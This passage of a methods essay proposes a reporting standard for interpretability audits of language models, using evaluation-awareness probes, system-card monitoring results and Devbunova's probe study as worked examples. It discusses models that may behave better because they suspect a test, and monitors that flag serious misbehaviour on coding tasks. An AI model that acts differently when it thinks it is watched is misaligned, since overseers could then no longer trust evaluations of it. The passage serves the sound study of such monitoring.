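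Anthropic again inhibited representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, instead uses a natural language autoencoder in its section on model internals. This tool turns an activation into a written explanation, so the researchers don't need a contrast set for each concept.

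Interpreting the results still requires a comparison. Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one, the explanations described a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise. It is hard to know how unusual this is without the rate of such explanations in ordinary conversations. The April card did include a control of this kind, in which only seven of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding sessions showed unspoken evaluation awareness. Anthropic cautions, however, that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

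OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, bases its alignment findings mainly on the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating. On coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness expressed in the reasoning can't explain that remaining difference, though awareness that the models never put into words still could.

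*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a passage saying that the company also uses "probes" to identify refusals in biology tests. It counts these refusals as successes to get an upper limit on the model's ability. If these are activation probes, that limit depends partly on the refusals in their training data.

### A proposed report

There is a precedent for a reporting standard in genomics, where researchers published guidelines in 2001 on the minimum information to give about a microarray experiment. Wijesooriya and colleagues credit the guidelines' rapid adoption with raising reporting standards, although similar proposals for computational biology have not caught on as widely.

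An interpretability audit could use the following format, which is a proposal. It gives the information in the order a reader would need it:

1. The claim, with its comparison. "This direction represents deception" would become "relative to honest answers to the same questions, deceptive answers lie further along this direction".
2. The source, size and construction of both sets, including any text that a model wrote and any examples that the researchers excluded.
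3. A balance table, with the frequency of each nuisance factor in each set.
4. The method's settings, such as the layer, token position and contrast strength, and how the researchers chose them.
5. The results with resampled examples and with at least two replacement backgrounds.
6. Null results, including what the method finds when the labels are shuffled.
7. Every attempt to falsify the interpretation, including the tests that the feature failed.
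8. The data, or an explanation of who can get access to them.

The balance table is especially useful for a difference in means, where the gap between a factor's frequencies in the two sets determines its weight in the result. The table can't include factors that nobody thought of, but a simple text classifier can expose some of them, as it did for the features that supposedly represented good reasoning.

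The format calls for two replacement backgrounds because, if a single replacement gives a different result, either it or the original background might be unusual. A second replacement can help the researcher work out which, although two backgrounds can also agree because they share a confound.

### The format applied to an evaluation-awareness probe

Devbunova's study makes a good example because most of the information is public. A balance table for the standard probe and the second probe, which used the crossed data, would look like this, with the share of evaluation prompts first and the share of deployment prompts second:

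| Nuisance factor | Standard training data | Crossed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | 100% and 0% | Present in both, shares not given |
| Text from ShareGPT | 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| Text rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 0% and 0% | 0% and a share not given |
| Length | Matched in 30 bins | Not matched across all four groups |
| Topic | Not given | Not given |

A reader could see from the ShareGPT row that source and label are still confounded. The second probe distinguishes prompts in four test datasets from prompts that originated in ShareGPT, which is a much narrower claim than "evaluation awareness."

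The rest of the report would contain these details:

| Item | What the paper supplies | What it doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Source and size | 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chat messages | The sizes of the other two groups |
| Construction | DeepSeek-V3 sorted the messages by type and rewrote only those that suited a benchmark | The number left out |
| Settings | Last token, ten layers, logistic regression with standard regularisation (C = 1) | How other settings would change the result |
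| Resampling | Five-fold cross-validation and one random seed | Error bars |
| Replacement backgrounds | None from another deployment source | At least two |
| Null results | A formal tone without benchmark layout had almost no effect | Results with shuffled labels |
| Failed tests | The standard probe classified 94.5% of rewritten chat messages as evaluation; both probes missed all 920 safety-test prompts | Tests of the second probe on new deployment sources |
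| Access | Public code, datasets and rewriting instructions | Nothing essential |

Some of the gaps matter more than others. DeepSeek-V3's selection of suitable messages doesn't undermine the main result for the standard probe, because the probe classified none of the original chat messages as evaluation, so the rate before rewriting was 0% whichever messages DeepSeek-V3 selected. Devbunova also found that rewriting messages in both a formal tone and a benchmark layout led the standard probe to classify 88% to 91% as evaluation, which supports the conclusion that the layout drives the effect.

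The missing group sizes make the second probe harder to assess. It misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten messages, but readers can't calculate the standard error without knowing how many there were. If there were 1,076 and a fifth were held out for testing, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points, and it would be larger for a smaller group.

The standard probe's near-perfect scores on benchmark questions and chat messages should also be labeled as measures of how well it fits its training groups, because Devbunova set aside no validation data for it. The probe's results on the rewritten messages are better evidence of what it learned.

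### Reading disagreement between contrasts

When two contrasts give different directions, the researcher should first check whether the gap is larger than resampling would produce. If it is, and both contrasts use the same target set, there is a simple way to investigate. Let *t* be the average target activation, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the averages of the two backgrounds. The difference between the two results is

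(*t* − *b*₁) − (*t* − *b*₂) = *b*₂ − *b*₁

Subtracting one direction from the other cancels the target set and leaves a contrast between the two backgrounds. In the earlier role-play example, the direction was *d* + 2.4*r*. If the background had contained as much role-play as the target set, the direction would have been *d*. The difference, 2.4*r*, is purely role-play, which the researcher could discover by looking at the honest answers that lie furthest along it. The target doesn't cancel so neatly for probes, so the most informative examples are those that the two probes rank most differently.

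If the difference is a nuisance factor, the researcher should prefer the background that balances it. If it is part of the property, as falsehood may be part of deception, both directions may be useful, and an audit should report them as two findings with different names.

Averaging the directions or taking a majority vote would be a poor solution, because three backgrounds with the same confound would outweigh one without it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

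### Reporting every background and choosing them in advance

An audit should list every background the researchers tried, because otherwise they could try many and report only the best result. Suppose a feature has no connection with the property, but each background has a 5% chance of showing a significant one. With ten independent backgrounds, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Real backgrounds often overlap, which lowers this figure, but a reader who sees only the successful background can't correct for the number tried.

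Researchers also have an incentive to keep the more impressive result. Bora and colleagues suggest that inadequate methods have an advantage because researchers prefer to present significant findings, and in their example the wrong background gave almost four times as many significant pathways. The list can still include a background that was a mistake, with a sentence explaining why the researchers rejected it.

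Choosing the backgrounds before seeing the results gives further protection, because researchers without a written plan could easily decide after a bad result that a replacement had been unsuitable. The plan could name the original background and both replacements, and state what would count as failure, such as an AUROC below 0.7 with either replacement. The researchers could add other backgrounds later if they marked them as additions.

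Anthropic's reuse of the same contrasts has some of this benefit, since nobody could have chosen them to suit the new model's results. But a design chosen in advance can still be flawed. The mouse ENCODE researchers had to choose their sequencing layout before they had any results from it, and it almost completely confounded species with batch.

### Cost, sensitive data and published test sets

Extra contrasts take time, and developers are often in a hurry before a release. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the alignment assessment of Opus 4.7, the model noted that the team had worked under "real time pressure" and would have liked longer to explain the evaluation-awareness results (*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*).

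For probes, the extra computation is small. With a replacement background of 1,000 prompts, the model has to process 1,000 more texts, and Devbunova ran a study on one GPU. By comparison, Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit investigations on each model for the September card, generally with many conversations in each. Most of the work would be writing and checking the new prompts, which researchers can do before the model is ready.

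Steering takes more work because each new vector requires another round of behavioural tests. The researchers could check the replacements with a smaller round. Anthropic used about 720 investigations per model to measure how its safeguards affected behaviour, so a reduced audit is practical. It would miss small changes, but it should reveal whether a large effect depends on one set of prompts.

A developer with sensitive data has a better reason to withhold the examples than the whole description. It may be unable to publish users' conversations or instructions for making a weapon, but it can usually publish the number of examples, their general source, the balance table and the results with other backgrounds. OpenAI, for example, gives the number of internal coding tasks and briefly describes some flagged cases without releasing the tasks. An outside auditor with access to the examples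 could check the labels and look for missing nuisance factors. For a closed model, the auditor would also need access to the activations, because the text alone isn't enough to reproduce the contrast.

If a contrast set is published, later models may train on it. OpenAI suggests that evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like contaminated ones, which the model saw in training. Familiarity matters most when it differs between the two sets being contrasted. MMLU, ARC and GSM8K have been public for years, so a probe that compares them with new chat messages might partly detect whether the model has seen the text before.

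Developers can reduce this risk by publishing a sample and the instructions for generating more, while keeping the examples used in the audit private. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private set, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later receives the set could use the hash to check that the developer finalized it before running the test.
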